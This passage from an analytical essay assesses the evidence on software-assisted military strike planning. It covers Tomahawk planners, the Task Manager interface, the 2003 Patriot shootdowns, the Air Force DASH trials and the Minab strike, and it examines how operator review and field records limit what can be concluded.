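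The comparison favors the software because it scores plans by the software's own goals. A coordinator who kept a ship out of the strike for a reason not included in the model would lose points. An unfilled requirement is stronger evidence of a planning failure, since filling the requirements is the purpose of the job and the software's results show it was possible. Newman and colleagues do not publish the coordinators' plans or their reasons, so readers can't check whether any omissions were deliberate.

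This test also compared people alone with software alone. In service, the coordinator works with the software and can assign a task to a particular ship, exclude a ship, or even choose a specific missile. Newman and colleagues considered these overrides essential because, in their experience, planners distrust "black box" tools they can't control and find ways to avoid them. One of their students added a function that shows why the heuristic could not assign a task and suggests changes, the most effective of which was shifting a launch window slightly. As with the jointly built plan in the earlier Tomahawk example, the person decides which constraints to relax and the software searches again.

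The Navy later hired a contractor to build the planner into its operational system. Newman and colleagues do not report how often coordinators have overridden the planner, or whether the overrides improved the plans.

### One operator in place of four

Once a ship has its tasks, its crew prepares and launches the missiles. In the early 2000s, the weapon control system organized its screens by function, so operators had to remember which window contained what they needed. Kellmeyer and Osga (2004) present an alternative, the Task Manager, in *From Legacy C2 Systems Toward Mission-Centered Design*. It shows each strike as a row of steps and uses colors to indicate progress and problems. Selecting a step opens the tools for it.

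Ten trained Tomahawk operators each worked alone through a 90-minute scenario with several strikes at once. The Navy would normally have given this work to a team of four over several hours. The operators had only about six hours of training on the new design, but they launched 309 of 312 missiles on time and rated their workload as low to average.

This impressive result doesn't establish that one operator with the new interface does as well as four with the old one. Kellmeyer and Osga report no results from a four-person team on the same scenario, or from single operators using the old screens. The interface also combined the Task Manager with other decision aids, so the trial can't separate their effects. A team of four has people to spare when equipment fails or somebody needs rest, and a count of punctual launches doesn't measure that advantage. The researchers also wanted better alerts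 for operators handling several tasks at once.

There is better evidence that the Task Manager reduced operators' workload. In a separate test, 21 US and British operators used the interface with and without it, in balanced order. In spare moments, they read a time from a card and judged whether the hands of a clock would form an acute or an obtuse angle. They answered about 60 more of these questions with the Task Manager, nearly twice as many as without it. They also worked through the main stages of a strike in about 11 minutes instead of 15. Much of their workload had evidently come from finding the right screen, which designers can make easier without letting software make any choices.

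The designers expected the Task Manager to enter service in 2006 and the fuller set of aids in 2008. Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick (2012), in *User-Centered Design*, describe a redesigned interface for the same weapon control system that was then in production, with fielding planned for 2015. They report that workload, errors and punctual launches improved in preliminary tests, but give no figures.

The Navy still maintains separate software for preparing targets and routes. In November 2025 it awarded Peraton $17.5 million to continue developing and supporting the Theater Mission Planning Center, which plans routes, distributes missions and manages strikes for Tomahawks (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Navy asks Peraton for mission planning and precise targeting system*, 2025). The work was due to finish in November 2026. The contract is evidence that the Navy continues to use and invest in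 the system, but not of how well people plan with it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known failures of automation in missile operations involved air defense. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April, Patriot fire killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Patriot crews were deciding whether to fire at an approaching object rather than replanning a mission, but they had to judge a computer's conclusion under severe time pressure.

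The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those that Iraq might have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed, and the crew fired.

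The board found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than recognizing false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications links to headquarters, which might have provided a wider picture. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In the F/A-18 case, US investigators likewise found that the Patriot system had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance throughout the war, the Defense Science Board found that the system's operating methods, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the displays and training to match.

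Cummings and other human factors researchers later cited the shootdowns as examples of automation bias. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for many years, also blamed excessive trust in the automation. This interpretation fits the Defense Science Board's criticism of training, but it fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado less well, because they did look for evidence against the software's mistaken conclusion and the missing reply seemed to confirm it.

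According to the British inquiry, the crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire, rather than simply missing the 15-second chance to veto an automatic launch. A longer veto period would not have corrected the classification criteria or repaired the Tornado's equipment. It might still have helped, because the aircraft's changing path would have given the software and the crew better information.

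### Drafting courses of action in the DASH trials

In 2025, the US Air Force tested planning software in three trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies and a military programming team built tools in a week or two. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during operations, worked on simulated problems with and without the tools.

Most of the published results come from the Air Force's own public affairs staff. Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) covers the first trial, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* covers the second, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* covers the third. The plan counts for the second trial come from a general's remarks to reporters, published in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI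 writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

| Trial | Job | People without the software | Software | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Identify possible actions against a target or other object | Baseline | Teams using it decided seven times faster | Software errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds | Software accuracy on par with people's |
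| DASH 3 | Draft complete courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |

In the first trial, all the battle managers worked without the software before facing similar scenarios with it. Practice could therefore account for some of the sevenfold improvement, but probably not all of it.

The speed figures for the second trial exclude the time needed to check the plans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Someone who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review one problem's solutions. The general, Robert Claude, said that some of the software's plans would not have worked and the mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suited the weather. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, although Henley reports that a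 single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, a reviewer would have to find three invalid plans in every ten, on average.

In the third trial, held in September 2025, military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain planned airstrikes, moved aircraft away from a damaged base and protected a drifting ship. The best tool's plans were valid twice as often as theirs.

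Colonel John Ohlund, who led the program, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had put the participants under stress and deliberately chosen problems outside their normal training. Some participants were junior, and one had only two years of training. Everyone received about 20 pages of new information beforehand, and the software retained all of it while the people forgot some. The company with the best tool had also reworked all of that material into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

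The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the people as a group. The best tool's score may be partly luck, so the fairest test would be to try it on a second set of problems. Luck is unlikely to explain a 49-point gap if there were many plans, but Henley does not say how many there were.

Weather is another reason not to treat the third trial as proof that developers had fixed the earlier mistakes. The simulation could not fully represent it, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures manually. If a tool still chose the wrong sensor for cloudy conditions, the error might have had few opportunities to appear.

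### Who judged the plans, and who edited them

"Viable and tactically valid" is a judgment whose meaning depends on who makes it. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither Breaking Defense nor Henley identifies the evaluators, gives their criteria, or states whether they knew which plans came from software. Evaluators who knew could have unintentionally judged the software's plans more leniently or more harshly.

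Operators seem to have edited at least some of the drafts. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of them "about 80% solutions" and said the software gave the team a starting point. This is consistent with the 97% figure, because a plan can be valid and still need work. Henley does not report how many drafts operators changed, how long the changes took, or whether the finished plans were better.

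The published results for the third trial therefore cover people working alone and software working alone, but not the combination that the Air Force intends to use. The software produces three bad drafts in 100, so operators who repaired all three but spoiled four good ones would do more harm than good. The Air Force would need the editing records to know whether review helped.

An earlier Air Force project shows that a large time saving may have little to do with planning decisions. *Emerging Innovations for Next Generation Mission Planning and Debrief* (Gluck, Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of Metis, a digital planning system, alongside Red Flag, a major air combat exercise. One experienced planner used Metis to plan two missions while the exercise staff planned the same missions in the usual way. The planner finished a first draft 130 minutes sooner on average.

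Exercise staff typically spent about 90 minutes printing, reading and copying the day's orders onto whiteboards, which Metis did in seconds. These tasks could therefore account for more than two-thirds of the saving. The lone planner may also have saved time by not having to reach agreement with dozens of other people.

### Larger trials in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force and Space Force tested a sequence of software tools from different companies. The first identified possible actions, the next matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the last added supporting forces to make a full course of action. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, who said that one task used to take the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they could complete five or six in that time.

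This is one participant's estimate, and Henley gives no accuracy figures. The operators also served as evaluators and suggested changes to developers sitting behind them. This helps developers improve the software but makes its performance hard to measure, because the tools, the operators' skill and the standard of judgment could all change during the trial. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), analysts were still studying the data afterward and had only initial trends, which pointed to faster decisions.

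Accuracy matters more when tools work in sequence. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. An operator who sees only the finished plan may have trouble telling which step went wrong. Reviewing each tool's output would make errors easier to trace, but would use up some of the time the tools save.

In a later DASH trial, held in July, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew through scenarios in which even the rules of engagement could change, so the trial was closer to replanning than the earlier ones. Henley (2026), in *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, reports that the tools recommended actions against targets and drafted courses of action. The Air Force Research Laboratory's software tracked crews' performance in baseline runs and in runs with the companies' tools. This is the right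 comparison for measuring what the tools add, but Henley gives no results for speed or quality.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The US military used AI-assisted planning on a much larger scale in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Palantir's Maven system, which helps staff find and select targets, contributed to strikes on more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

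Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

These reports don't establish whether anyone accepted a machine-generated plan without changes. The software might have proposed the school as a target, ranked a target that a person had proposed, or only displayed old information about the site. A person might have approved its output at a glance, or checked it against other records that were also out of date. In the last case, that person would have looked for contrary evidence and found none, much like the Tornado crew. An official finding that a person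 approved the strike would not show which of these things happened, because approval is consistent with all of them.

### What field records leave out

To learn whether planning software improves decisions, investigators need to know what would have happened without it, but wars and accidents have no control group. Commanders may also use the software most on the busiest days, when mistakes would be more common anyway, so comparing days with and without it could make a useful tool look harmful.

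Shadow planning is a partial solution in which the software plans for the same problem as the regular staff, but nobody acts on its plan. Newman and colleagues did something similar with their exercise records, and Gluck and colleagues did it at Red Flag. This compares software with people safely, but it can't show how people would behave if they saw the software's plan. An exercise could test that by randomly assigning crews to work with or without the tool.

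Rejected options are also missing from the public evidence. An inquiry may follow if an operator approves a bad plan and it causes an accident, but there is usually nothing to investigate if the operator rejects the plan. The Patriot inquiries explain two occasions when crews fired at friendly aircraft, but they don't provide a rate, which would require a count of the times crews recognized a false alarm and held fire. Reviewers can't tell from the final plan alone whether an operator approved it carefully, so a useful log would also preserve the software's first proposal, the alternatives, the information the operator opened and every change.

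Even a complete log would not show which plan was best. After a real strike, researchers see only the result of the chosen plan, and a poor plan can succeed by luck, whereas in a laboratory they can plant an error and know which plans are wrong. Gluck and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a plan optimal in such uncertain conditions. They cite an evaluation in which most of their planning software's output resembled experts' plans as closely as the experts' plans resembled one another. This comparison is a reasonable check for obvious faults, but it would not detect a mistake shared by the experts and the software.

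Even in the field, investigators can identify some errors definitively by checking whether an aircraft had enough fuel, whether a missile could reach its target, and whether every task had a missile. For other errors, the organizers of an exercise could have several experts score the plans without knowing who or what produced them. The organizers could also include a few plans with known faults, as laboratory researchers do, and count how many the operators approve.
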